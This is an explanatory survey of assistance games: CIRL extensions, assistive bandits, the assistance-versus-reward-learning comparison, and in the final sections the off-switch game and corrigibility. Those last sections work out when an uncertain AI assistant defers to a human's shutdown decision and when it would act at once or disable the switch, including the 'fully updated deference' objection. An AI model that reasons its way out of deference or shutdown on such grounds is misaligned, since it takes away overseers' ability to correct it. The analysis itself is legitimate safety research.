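Chan's first example is also about tea and coffee. A person has one drink a day. They like only one of the two, but they have tried neither, and each is equally likely to be the one they like. The drink they like is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and making a drink themselves subtracts 0.1. The assistant can make a drink before they get up or leave the choice to them.

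If the person already knew their taste, the assistant should watch for one day and then make the same drink every morning. When the person does not know, their first choice is a guess, and repeating it forever earns 0.5 a day on average. Doing nothing would be better, because the person would soon learn what they like and then earn 0.9 a day. The best plan is for the assistant to make a drink on the first day, so that the person learns something, and let them choose on the second, so that it can see what they learned. From then on it makes the right drink and the pair earns 1 a day.

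This example also shows why a belief about θ is no longer enough for the assistant to choose the best action. On the first morning, its belief is 50% tea and 50% coffee, and it should make a drink. On the second morning, its belief is the same because it did not see whether the person enjoyed the first cup, but now it should let them choose.

In a CIRL game the human learns nothing private after the start, but here they learn something private after every cup. The assistant therefore also needs a belief about what the human believes, and the reduction behind Theorem 1 fails.

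Chan recovered a version of it by limiting the human's memory to a finite set of states, Φ. The reduced problem then has |S|·|Θ|·|Φ| hidden states instead of |S|·|Θ|. In the drinks example, three memory states are enough: the person has not learned their taste, knows they like tea, or knows they like coffee. A human who remembered every action by both players would need far more. With two human actions, three assistant actions and 15 days, there are up to 6¹⁵ histories, or about 470 billion. *More Than Irrational* (2025) faces a similar difficulty with people who have biased beliefs, because its assistant has to track a person's changing cognitive state as well as the parameters that describe that person.

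In Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, the problem becomes simple enough to prove things about. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. Each round has three steps:

- The human suggests an arm, based on the payouts they have seen so far.
- The assistant sees the suggestion and pulls that arm or a different one.
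- The human sees which arm the assistant pulled and how much it paid. The assistant does not see the payout.

Regret is the total shortfall compared with always pulling the best arm. Chan and colleagues first considered a human who already knows which arm is best but sometimes suggests the wrong one. An assistant can pull whichever arm the human has suggested most often, and its total expected regret stays finite however long the game lasts. If there are two arms whose average payouts differ by 0.5, and the human suggests the better one 90% of the time, their formula limits the expected regret to 1.25. When a player has to learn a bandit from scratch, regret on some bandits keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

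The same assistant can fail permanently when the human is learning. Suppose the human always suggests the arm with the best record so far. An unluckily low early reward can put them off the better arm, and the assistant, which takes repeated suggestions as evidence of knowledge, keeps pulling the worse one. The human then never sees anything that would change their mind. Chan and colleagues proved that in some bandits this happens with positive probability, so the average regret never falls to zero. If the assistant instead tries every arm now and then, less and less often, and otherwise follows the most common suggestion, the average regret does fall to zero, provided that the human most often suggests the arm with the best record.

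A person who learns better is not always easier to help. One crude strategy is to suggest the same arm again if it just paid out and a random different one if it did not. Someone who plays this way alone keeps losing at a steady rate. But if every payout is either 0 or 1, the assistant can infer from each suggestion exactly what the last pull paid. It can then do as well as the best possible bandit player, even though it never sees a payout.

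Chan and colleagues also proved that for any assistant to pull a wrong arm with probability at most f, the human's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f)·log₂N − 1 bits of information about which of the N arms is best. With 16 arms and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 2.6 bits.

They then trained assistants for simulated humans in games with four arms and 50 rounds. The table shows how much total reward each assistant added or lost, compared with the human playing alone.

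| Simulated human | Assistant with the correct human model | Assistant that assumes the human knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm in proportion to its chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
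| Plays close to optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that the human already knew the answer made the assistant worse than no assistant in four cases out of five. The small loss in the last row of the middle column comes from imperfect training, since an assistant could always have copied the human. All five humans were short programs, so the results are weak evidence about how real people learn, but they show that the wrong human model can make an assistant harmful. Hadfield-Menell adds in his dissertation that if the assistant misreads a human who uses suggestions purely as signals, the pair can do arbitrarily badly.

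### More than one human

CIRL also assumes a single human. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending it to groups, and in 2020 Fickinger and colleagues did so with games in which the assistant serves N people who may want very different things.

The first assumption to be dropped is the shared reward. In a CIRL game the human can never gain by misleading the assistant, because both receive the same reward. Suppose instead that two people share one pot and the assistant maximises the sum of their rewards. Coffee is worth 6 to Ana and 3 to Ben, and tea is worth 4 to Ana and 8 to Ben. The assistant makes tea, since its total is 12 and coffee's is 9. If Ana can convince the assistant that coffee is worth 10 to her and tea nothing, the totals become 13 for coffee and 8 for tea, and it makes coffee. Ana gains 2, Ben loses 5, and the assistant has no obvious way to tell that she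 exaggerated.

Fickinger and colleagues note that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to assistance games with several people. The best known, by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, shows that when at least three options can win, every voting rule short of a dictatorship sometimes gives a voter a reason to vote insincerely. Fickinger and colleagues looked for a partial remedy in their "bandit apprentice" game, where people first demonstrate their preferences by pulling arms themselves and the assistant then acts for the group. To feign a preference, a person has to pull an arm they like less and accept a lower reward, so they have less reason to lie.

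### Hidden worlds and changing goals

In CIRL, both players see the whole state of the world. *NOPA* (2023), which describes a home assistant, observes that this assumption is common in work on helping with unknown goals. The assumption is unrealistic, since a person knows what is in their own cupboard and the assistant may know what is on sale today. When each player sees things the other does not, private information builds up on both sides during play, and the game loses the feature that made CIRL easier than a general Dec-POMDP. The assistant also gains some control over what the human sees, which creates new safety problems.

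In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a game that two players, a human and an assistant, play for T rounds. The human observes a hidden state of the world, and the assistant sees only what the human does. The paper's algorithms reach a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint policy in hindsight, with a total shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, under the usual assumptions about which problems are hard.

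The value of θ does not change during a CIRL game either. Fern and colleagues' assistant gets a new goal in each episode, which suits someone saving one file after another. Goals that change mid-task are harder to handle because old evidence becomes less reliable. If an assistant is 95% sure that a person wants tea, and there is a 20% chance that they switch overnight, it should be only 77% sure the next morning (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77).

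A deeper problem arises if the assistant can influence what the person wants. Suppose it earns reward each day according to the person's tastes that day. It then has a reason to get the person to like whatever is easiest to make. The definition also leaves open whether the person's earlier or later preferences should count.

### A human who does not teach

In an optimal CIRL policy pair, the human takes the assistant's belief into account when choosing actions. Most practical work instead fixes the human's policy in advance, as Fern and colleagues did. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and his co-authors with showing that the assistant's best response then solves a single-agent POMDP, called an assistance POMDP. Fern and colleagues had used nearly the same name in 2007.

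Fixing the human's policy makes the problem smaller, but the human can no longer adapt, and the solution depends entirely on the human model. Laidlaw and colleagues simplify further by assuming that the human's choices depend only on the state and θ. They cite the 2016 paper for the claim that an optimal human needs nothing more, but in the 2016 result the human's policy also depends on the assistant's belief. For example, suppose the human wants one of four drinks and has two gestures, neither of which changes the state. Two gestures in a row can identify any drink, but only if the human can choose the second based on what the first conveyed.

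Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show what an assistant can lose by assuming that the human acts as if alone. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and have already stacked two. One shape needs the next block at the side. The other needs a block at the side and a block on top, in either order. A person working alone on the second shape would start with the side half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the first shape is b, then after it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

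b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2 this is only one third. The robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Whenever b is below one third, no move by the human will prevent this, however rational the robot thinks the human is.

A robot reasons differently if it expects the human to communicate. A human who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by putting the block on top. This human put it at the side, so the robot concludes that they want the first. The human loses nothing by signalling this way, because putting the block at the side was the right move anyway.

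### Three test cases

An assistance game is a model of a situation, and any device that acts for a person can be treated as a player in one, whether or not it plays well.

An ordinary thermostat is not really a player in an assistance game, because it takes the number on the dial as its objective and has no uncertainty about it. The person has a comfortable temperature in mind, and turning the dial gives information about it. If someone comes home cold and turns the dial to 28 °C, hoping the room will warm up faster, the thermostat heats the room to 28 °C. An assistant with a belief about what people mean when they do this might heat at full power and stop at 21 °C.

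Autocomplete is closer to an assistance game. The programmer has a hidden goal, which Laidlaw and colleagues suggest representing as the set of tests the finished code should pass. Both players see the same file, and the programmer can accept or ignore a suggestion, much as in Fern and colleagues' helper-action model. But autocomplete's objective differs from the programmer's. A program trained to predict the next word will suggest a three-letter word that is 90% likely to be right over a twenty-letter function name that is 30% likely. The short word saves 2.7 keystrokes on average and the long one saves 6, so an assistant that shared the programmer's reward would suggest the function name. Laidlaw and colleagues also object that such tools cannot ask what an ambiguous task means, and that they predict the user's actions instead of complementing them.

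A chatbot that asks a clarifying question looks like the clearest case. Suppose the right answer is worth 10, a wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question delays the answer by one step, which multiplies its value by 0.9. If a request has two possible meanings with probabilities of 60% and 40%, answering at once is worth 6 and asking first is worth 9. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, answering at once is worth 9.5 and asking first is still worth 9, so the question would waste the person's time. A chatbot scripted to ask a question before every answer would behave correctly on the first request and wrongly on the second.

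## Assistance and reward learning compared

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and nine co-authors, including Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, argued that the main reason to prefer assistance games to reward learning is that an agent in an assistance game considers learning and acting together. A chatbot has to do this, for example, when it weighs each clarifying question against the delay it causes. They presented the paper that December at the first workshop on cooperative AI, part of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and Cooperative AI lists it among the workshop's four best papers.

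Shah said on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, that the model was not new and that he and his co-authors wanted to explain what was so good about it.

### Learning what to do and learning how

In *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a design based on reward learning. The reward model specifies what the system should do, and reinforcement learning is used to find out how to do it. This split lets engineers improve either part without redesigning the other, and it means users only have to judge results, which is often easier than producing them.

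The older plan of inferring human values by IRL made the same split on a much larger scale. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes a naive version in which the AI would learn values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and would finish all of this learning before it did anything.

In an assistance game, a single policy both learns and acts, and it gathers information about θ only when doing so helps it earn more reward.

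Shah said on TalkRL that the 2020 paper is about what a system does once it is running, while most work on human feedback is about how to train a system. Developers could use human feedback to train either a system that behaves like an assistant or one that first settles on a reward and then maximises it. If people rate whole conversations and prefer those in which the chatbot asked a useful question, training on their ratings can produce a chatbot that asks useful questions. The argument in the 2020 paper therefore doesn't count against every system trained with RLHF.

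### The two problems side by side

To compare the two approaches fairly, Shah and his co-authors defined each as a mathematical problem with its own kind of solution. A reward learning problem has these parts:

- A world with states, actions, transitions and a discount factor, but no reward.
- A set of possible reward parameters Θ, a reward function for each θ, and a prior probability for each θ.
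- A set of questions and a set of answers. A question can be a pair of outputs to compare, or simply a request for a demonstration.
- A human model that gives the probability of each answer c to each question q, written P(c | q, θ).
- The number of questions that the system may ask.

The solution has two parts. One is a rule for choosing questions, which can depend on the earlier answers. The other is a rule that takes all the answers and returns a policy for acting in a world that doesn't include the human.

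An assistance problem makes the human part of the environment. It combines an assistance game with a fixed human policy π^H, which gives the probability of each human action for every situation and every θ. The assistant's questions and the human's answers are ordinary actions. The solution is a single policy that chooses the assistant's next action based on everything that has happened so far.

| | Reward learning problem | Assistance problem |
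|---|---|---|
| The human's role | Answers questions from outside the world | Acts inside the world |
| When evidence about θ arrives | Before the first action | At any time |
| What the human model predicts | Answers | All of the human's actions |
| Solution | A questioning rule and an acting rule | One policy |

Assistance and reward learning both allow for uncertainty about the reward. On Shah's account, the learning stage of a reward learner can pass on a probability distribution over rewards, and the acting stage then maximises the expected reward. IRL also works this way, although many algorithms that combine it with deep learning settle on a single reward. The acting stage could also cautiously maximise the worst-case reward, or the reward at the fifth percentile. The two approaches differ in whether the system can account for future learning when it plans.

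### From a game to an assistance POMDP

With the human's policy fixed, the human becomes a part of the environment whose behaviour happens to depend on a hidden quantity, and the assistant faces an assistance POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s but not θ. When it takes action a^R, the probability that the human does a^H and the world moves to s′ is

π^H(a^H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R).

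Here the human's action depends only on the current state and θ, which keeps the formula short. If the human also remembers earlier events, the state has to include that memory. The transition probabilities T do not depend on θ, so all the evidence about θ comes from the human's action. Bayes' rule turns a belief b into a new belief b′, where

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π^H(a^H | s, θ).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The value of being in state s with belief b is then

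V(s, b) = max over a^R of Σ b(θ) · π^H(a^H | s, θ) · [R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · V(s′, b′)],

where the first sum runs over every θ and every human action, and the second over every next state.

The b′ at the end of this equation makes the assistant value information. When the assistant evaluates an action, it counts the future reward it could earn using its updated belief. Replacing b′ with b would give an assistant that plans as if its belief would never change. It would maximise the average reward function under its present belief, like the assistant in the deployment phase of the office-supplies game.

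Fixing the human's policy also removes the human's incentive to teach. In the office-supplies game, a human with θ = 0.49 does best by making one of each item. A designer who assumes an expert human excludes this choice, and no algorithm for the resulting assistance POMDP can recover the lost reward.

A designer could instead define π^H so that the human teaches. The assistant would then interpret the human's actions correctly, but the teaching would be the designer's assumption rather than a result derived from the game.

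### When one problem can replace the other

The main formal result in the 2020 paper by Shah and his co-authors is that reward learning is equivalent to assistance with two restrictions. The game must have two phases, with all the learning in the first and all the action in the second. It must also be communicative, which means roughly that the human only provides information.

A reward learning problem can be turned into an assistance problem by reserving the first k steps of the game for questions. During those steps, the assistant can only ask questions and the human can only answer them. The world doesn't change, and there is no reward. From step k + 1, the human does nothing and the assistant acts in the world. Any questioning rule and acting rule can be combined into one policy for this game. Discounting the first k steps multiplies the value of every policy by the same γᵏ, so the best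 policy stays the same.

The conversion also works in the other direction, because the solution to an assistance problem with both restrictions can be split in two at the end of the first phase. The first part chooses questions. The second part starts with a belief that will never change, so it only has to maximise the average reward under that belief, as the acting stage of a reward learner does.

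Without the restrictions, the problem can no longer be divided this way. If the human will reveal something at step 20, the assistant's best action at step 5 may depend on the fact that it will learn this later. A reward learner can't take that future information into account when it plans.

An optimal assistant can therefore never do worse than an optimal reward learner in the same situation, provided that both have the same correct human model. The assistant could always ask all its questions before acting, and it will choose another strategy only if that yields more reward. Its advantage over the reward learner depends on how often another strategy does so, and by how much.

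### The argument step by step

The case for assistance has four premises:

1. The system does not know the person's goal at the start, and some evidence about it arrives only later.
2. A reward learner acts as if it will learn nothing more about the goal.
3. In some tasks it is best to start work before the evidence arrives, to hold back a question until it matters, or to learn from the person during the task.
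4. A single policy can do all of these things, and can also copy anything a reward learner does.

The conclusion is that an optimal assistant does at least as well as an optimal reward learner in every task, and better in some. The claims about what each kind of system can do follow from the definitions. The other two premises are about the world, so Shah and his co-authors illustrated them with small simulated tasks. They looked for three kinds of behaviour that an assistant can show and a reward learner cannot.

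### Acting before the answer arrives

In the paper's first example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, so a guess would probably be wrong. But all three pies need the same crust, so an assistant can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, and ask which filling she wants before adding it, as Shah explained on TalkRL.

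This plan includes a question partway through, and the last step depends on the answer. A reward learner cannot represent this plan because the stage that plans the baking has no action for asking questions. It has to finish learning before it plans the baking, and it can't start learning until Alice is back.

To see how much reward this loses, suppose that making the dough takes three steps, Alice is away for three steps, and asking her and adding the filling take one step each. The right pie is worth 1 when finished, the wrong pie is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

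| Step | Reward learner | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Waits for Alice | Makes the dough |
| 4 | Asks Alice | Asks Alice |
| 5 | Starts the dough | Adds the filling and finishes |
| 6–7 | Finishes the dough | |
| 8 | Adds the filling and finishes | |
| Value | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |

The assistant's pie is worth about 37% more, though both systems asked the same question and got the same answer. The whole difference comes from three steps of work the assistant did that would be useful whatever Alice said.

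The reward learner has another option, which is to ask nothing and bake its best guess. It would then finish at step 4, which is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 if the guess is right. With three equally likely pies the guess is worth only 0.22, so it is better to wait and ask. But if the robot knows that Alice nearly always wants apple, guessing becomes attractive:

| Chance that the best guess is right | Reward learner | Assistant |
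|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.43 (asks) | 0.59 (asks) |
| 0.8 | 0.52 (guesses) | 0.59 (asks) |
| 0.95 | 0.62 (guesses) | 0.62 (guesses) |

The reward learner starts to guess once its chance of being right is above about 0.66, and the gap shrinks from there. Above 0.9 the assistant guesses too, and the gap disappears. Planning around a future answer is therefore most useful when the system knows little about the goal, the answer will come late, and much of the work is the same for every goal.

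The pie example resembles the delayed specification games mentioned earlier, in which the human announces the whole reward at some time t. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses these games in the formalism of Shah and his co-authors. If rewards before time t count as usual, the assistant should maximise

E[reward before t] + γᵗ · E[V*(s_t; θ)],

where V*(s_t; θ) is the most it could earn from the state it is in at time t if it then knew θ. Both averages are over the possible values of θ.

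In the pie example, the robot knows the answer after four steps. If the dough is ready by then, the robot's state is worth 0.9 under every possible θ, for a total of 0.9⁴ × 0.9 ≈ 0.59. If the dough is not ready, the state is worth 0.9⁴ under every θ, for a total of 0.9⁴ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.43. Making dough earns no reward by itself, but it lets the robot make any of the three pies soon afterward.

### Asking only what matters

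Reward learners can also ask questions, which researchers call active learning. Shah and his co-authors claimed that the benefit of assistance is that the system's questions will be relevant to what it is going to do.

Shah described a new household robot that asks its owner what time they like to have dinner, what colour they would paint the house if they ever painted it, and where they would prefer to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Only the first is clearly a sensible question, but all three answers are informative about θ, so a system whose task is to learn θ has no reason to skip any of them. A person in the robot's position would not ask about the aliens, because the answer will almost certainly never matter. Shah argued that the part of the system that asks questions can predict whether an answer will matter only if it has information from the part that plans.

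The example somewhat overstates the difference. A designer could give the questioning stage a forecast of which situations the robot is likely to meet, and it would then skip questions about Martians too. The formal definition allows this because it lets the designer choose the questioning rule based on the reward the whole system will eventually earn. But a reward learner still cannot wait to see whether a situation comes up before asking about it.

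Suppose asking a question lowers the reward by 1 because it takes Alice's time, and the answer adds 5 if a certain situation arises. If the chance of this is 10%, asking in advance yields 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5 on average, so the reward learner does better not to ask and gets 0. The assistant asks only if the situation arises, and averages 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4. If the chance is 50%, asking in advance is worthwhile and averages 1.5, but waiting averages 2 because half the time there is no need to ask.

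The advantage of waiting grows with the number of unlikely situations. If there are a hundred, each with a 1% chance, a reward learner has to ask a hundred questions to prepare for all of them, while the assistant asks one on average.

All of this assumes that Alice will be available when the situation arises. If the robot knows she will be on a plane, it should ask her before she leaves, even about something with only a 50% chance of happening. An assistant can do this too, because it plans its questions along with its other actions. Its advantage is that it can choose when to ask, including at the beginning when that is best.

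### Learning from ordinary actions

In both examples so far, a person answers questions. In the paper's remaining kind of example, the human does part of the work and the assistant learns by watching. Shah illustrates this with a kitchen robot. It starts with something obviously useful, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, while Alice begins to collect ingredients for a pie. The robot notices and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

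The robot's choices still followed its belief about θ, even though nobody asked or answered anything. Suppose that Alice is equally likely to want pie or cake. Fetching the right tool is worth 2 because it saves her work, and fetching the wrong one is worth −3 because she has to put it away. Loading the dishwasher is worth 0.5 either way. Fetching a tool is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 on average, so the robot should load the dishwasher. Then Alice takes out a pie tin, which she is nine times as likely to do if she wants pie as if she wants cake, and the robot's belief that she wants pie rises to 90%. Fetching the tool for a pie is now worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so the robot should do that instead.

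A reward learner could acquire the same knowledge, but it would watch Alice make an entire pie before helping with the next one. IRL usually requires an even less natural demonstration, in which a person operates the robot remotely through the whole task. An assistant can learn and help in the same episode, as long as it knows enough about kitchens and likely goals to be fairly confident early on.

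The evidence can even come from before the assistant arrived. Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, starts from the observation that a room where people have been living is already arranged largely as they want it. A robot can infer from an unbroken vase on a table that someone cares about it, but only if the robot knows that vases break easily and do not repair themselves.

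A robot that maximises a reward inferred in this way will strongly prefer to leave everything as it is, because the observed state looks like the best possible one. Shah calls this status quo bias. To avoid it, he uses a model in which the robot must maximise a reward that only the human knows. The robot uses what it learns from the room to form an initial belief about θ, and can revise that belief when it sees what people do next. It would be careful with the vase but could still clear the table when someone asked.

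### Alternating between learning and acting

In practice, a reward learner can alternate between learning and acting instead of learning once and then acting forever. It might spend ten steps learning about the reward, ten steps acting, ten more learning, and so on. Shah said on TalkRL that people often suggested this, so he and his co-authors named it interactive reward learning in order to show why it does not solve the problem. The learning and acting parts still exchange only the current belief.

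In the simplest version of the pie example, interactive reward learning does as well as assistance. Suppose the system acts for three steps and may then ask a question. During those steps it expects no more information, so it plans to make dough and then add the filling Alice seems most likely to want. The first three steps of this plan are the same as the assistant's. The system then asks Alice at step 4 and adds the right filling at step 5, so its pie is also worth 0.59.

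This success depends on luck. If there is also a frozen apple pie that takes one step to heat, and Alice will eat only one pie, then heating it at once is worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30, since there is one chance in three that she wants apple. Making the dough and then guessing is worth only 0.22. A system that plans without accounting for future learning will therefore heat the frozen pie, and by the time it is allowed to ask what she wants, the answer can no longer help. The assistant instead makes the dough and asks, because that is worth 0.59.

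The acting stage gives no weight to keeping options open, because its planning doesn't account for the system soon being better able to choose between them. Short phases reduce the damage by giving the system less time to do something it can't undo, but they don't remove the problem, because an irreversible action can take a single step, as with the frozen pie. The schedule is also fixed in advance, so the system may get its chance to ask while Alice is still at the office.

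Leike and colleagues recommended in 2018 that developers keep collecting feedback while the policy is training. Their main reason was that a policy trained against a fixed reward model can find and exploit the model's errors. This helps with a different problem from the one the 2020 paper describes. New feedback corrects the reward model, but at each moment the policy is still learning to maximise the current one.

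A more practical version of the objection is that most tasks recur. If Alice's favourite pie never changes, the reward learner only has to ask once. On every later evening both systems bake the right pie in four steps, worth 0.66. The assistant's advantage of 0.16 on the first evening then averages about 0.005 an evening over a month. If Alice wants something different each day, the assistant has that advantage every evening.

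The benefit of assistance depends on how much a system still has to find out during each task. A machine that sorts one kind of parcel loses almost nothing by learning the goal beforehand. A household robot or a writing assistant starts each new job without knowing something important about what the person wants, and earlier feedback cannot supply it.

### The price of a better optimum

The definitions compare the best possible assistant with the best possible reward learner. Shah acknowledged this limit on TalkRL, explaining that the paper sets out the mathematics and considers agents that are optimal for it, in order to examine the question "is the optimal thing, actually, the thing that we want". It does not address how to build such an agent.

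Building an assistant is harder than building a reward learner. An optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and revise all of them as it watches her. If her goal consisted of 20 independent yes-or-no preferences, there would be about a million possibilities, and with 40, about a trillion. The assistant also has to plan over the beliefs it might hold in the future. A reward learner may have to consider just as many possibilities while it is learning, but when it starts to act, it can average them into one reward function and solve an ordinary MDP.

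An engineer with limited resources will not reach the optimum with either approach. In the pie example, the assistant loses its advantage if its planner finds only a plan worth less than 0.43, the value the simpler system gets by waiting and then following a recipe. The proof that an assistant can copy any reward learner shows that a suitable policy exists but doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find it. As recently as 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

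Both approaches also need a human model, and neither includes a way to get one. Shah's example on TalkRL is a robot that tries to infer what people care about from how the world looks. It would notice the trucks and cargo ships that carry food and conclude that people care about eating. It would also notice that rich countries spend only a small part of their budgets on feeding people elsewhere and, if it assumes people are noisily rational, conclude that these countries care only a little about doing so. Shah thought this might well be accurate, judging by what the countries do instead of what they say, but that it may not be what anyone wanted the robot to learn. An assistant and a reward learner with the same human model would make the same inference.

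The assistant also relies on its model to predict what the human will do next. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Alice wants apple. An assistant that expects her home after three steps will make the dough and wait for her, since waiting is worth 0.59 and guessing is worth 0.52. If she is away for eight steps and the assistant keeps expecting her at any moment, it finishes at step 10, and the pie is worth 0.35. A reward learner that guessed would have done better. Chan and colleagues also found that, for simulated gamblers, an assistant with the wrong human model can be worse than no assistant.

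De Peuter and Kaski's *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* responds to this weakness in two ways. Earlier work on assistance, including the 2020 paper, could handle human biases only if the designer knew them in advance. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant has to infer the biases of the person it is helping. The assistant also only gives advice, so the person remains the main decision maker. People can then reject a suggestion that comes from a misunderstanding, although their biases may lead them to reject good suggestions too.

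The tests in the 2020 paper are also very small. The three behaviours appear when a computer solves the equations, which is useful evidence that the definitions work as intended, but the tests cannot show how often such situations come up in real tasks or how much people would gain. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar complaint about other early experiments with assistance games, which used small two-dimensional grids, about ten or fewer possible values of θ, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. They later compared the two approaches in a far larger environment, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

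Shah did not plan to continue the technical work. He told TalkRL that there was plenty left to do, such as finding algorithms that optimise the paper's mathematics directly, but that he thought other work would achieve more. He still agreed with the paper's main point, that AI systems should learn about the goal while acting on it instead of working out human values first and then optimising for them. He expected to keep arguing for this at DeepMind. He also described another approach that he thought might be closer to where deep learning was heading. In this approach, people evaluate particular behaviours of a system, including hypothetical ones, without trying to specify the task for every possible situation.

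## What goal uncertainty was meant to secure, and the objections

Researchers at CHAI expected assistance games to make machines safer as well as more useful. In the usual design, an engineer writes the objective into the machine, and a person who later tries to switch it off is an obstacle to that objective. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so even a machine with no survival instinct has a reason to protect its switch. In an assistance game, the objective stays with the human and the machine has only a belief about it, which is why Russell made uncertainty one of his three principles. Someone reaching for the switch is then evidence that the machine is about to do something they don't want.

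In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to make a machine with a fixed objective accept correction and shutdown, a property they called corrigibility. At best they got a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal could give a machine a positive reason to leave the switch alone. If so, deference would follow from the machine's objective, and designers would not have to add it separately.

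### The off-switch game

Each player in the game makes at most one decision. The assistant is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the assistant does not. The assistant can:

- act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene, which earns U
- switch itself off, which earns 0
- propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it, which earns U, or presses the switch, which earns 0

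Suppose the assistant believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the assistant waits for a decision from a human who never makes mistakes, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

The assistant gains from waiting only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth −1, and the assistant would do better to switch itself off.

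Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistant never loses by deferring to a faultless human, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit it would give up by never acting and the expected harm it would do by always acting. If the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20, these are 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the gain is 6. The researchers compare this result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the assistant learns from the human's decision whether the action's utility, U, is positive.

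Unlike the assistant in the deployment phase of the office-supplies game, this one still has something to learn. If it acted on the average value of −2, it would switch itself off and miss out on the value of 6.

### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, they sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

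With an error rate e of 10%, waiting is worth 4.6, so the assistant still defers. If e is above 3/7, or about 43%, waiting has negative value and the assistant switches itself off.

An assistant that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − e) by waiting. It never gains by deferring, and it loses if the human can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is certain that it should drive safely to the school, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

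Their own analysis assumes a noisily rational human, who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. Someone like this who blocks a +10 action 10% of the time would allow a −20 action only about 1% of the time, and waiting would be worth 5.3 instead of 4.6. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

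Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and its slope, π′(U), measures how strongly approval responds to U. C is the event that the human overrules what the assistant would have done alone. The second term is the value that would be lost if overruling happened at random. The first term is larger when the assistant is more uncertain and when the human's decisions track U more closely. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

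Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether assistants should be as uncertain as possible, as the formula might suggest. They used a version of the game where the assistant also receives a noisy signal of what the human wants. The assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of the signal. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

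### Fully updated deference

An uncertain assistant defers because the human knows something it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the assistant would do even better to learn what the human knows. Once it had learned everything it could from people, it would have no reason to defer to them. He called this the problem of fully updated deference.

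The example with +10 and −20 shows how the incentive fades as the assistant becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, faultless human | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

If the human errs 10% of the time, the assistant stops deferring when its confidence passes about 94.7%. With a 1% error rate, the threshold is about 99.5%. At 99% confidence, even a faultless human adds only 0.2 to the expected payoff, so a small penalty for asking would end deference. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result depends on human feedback carrying no such penalty.

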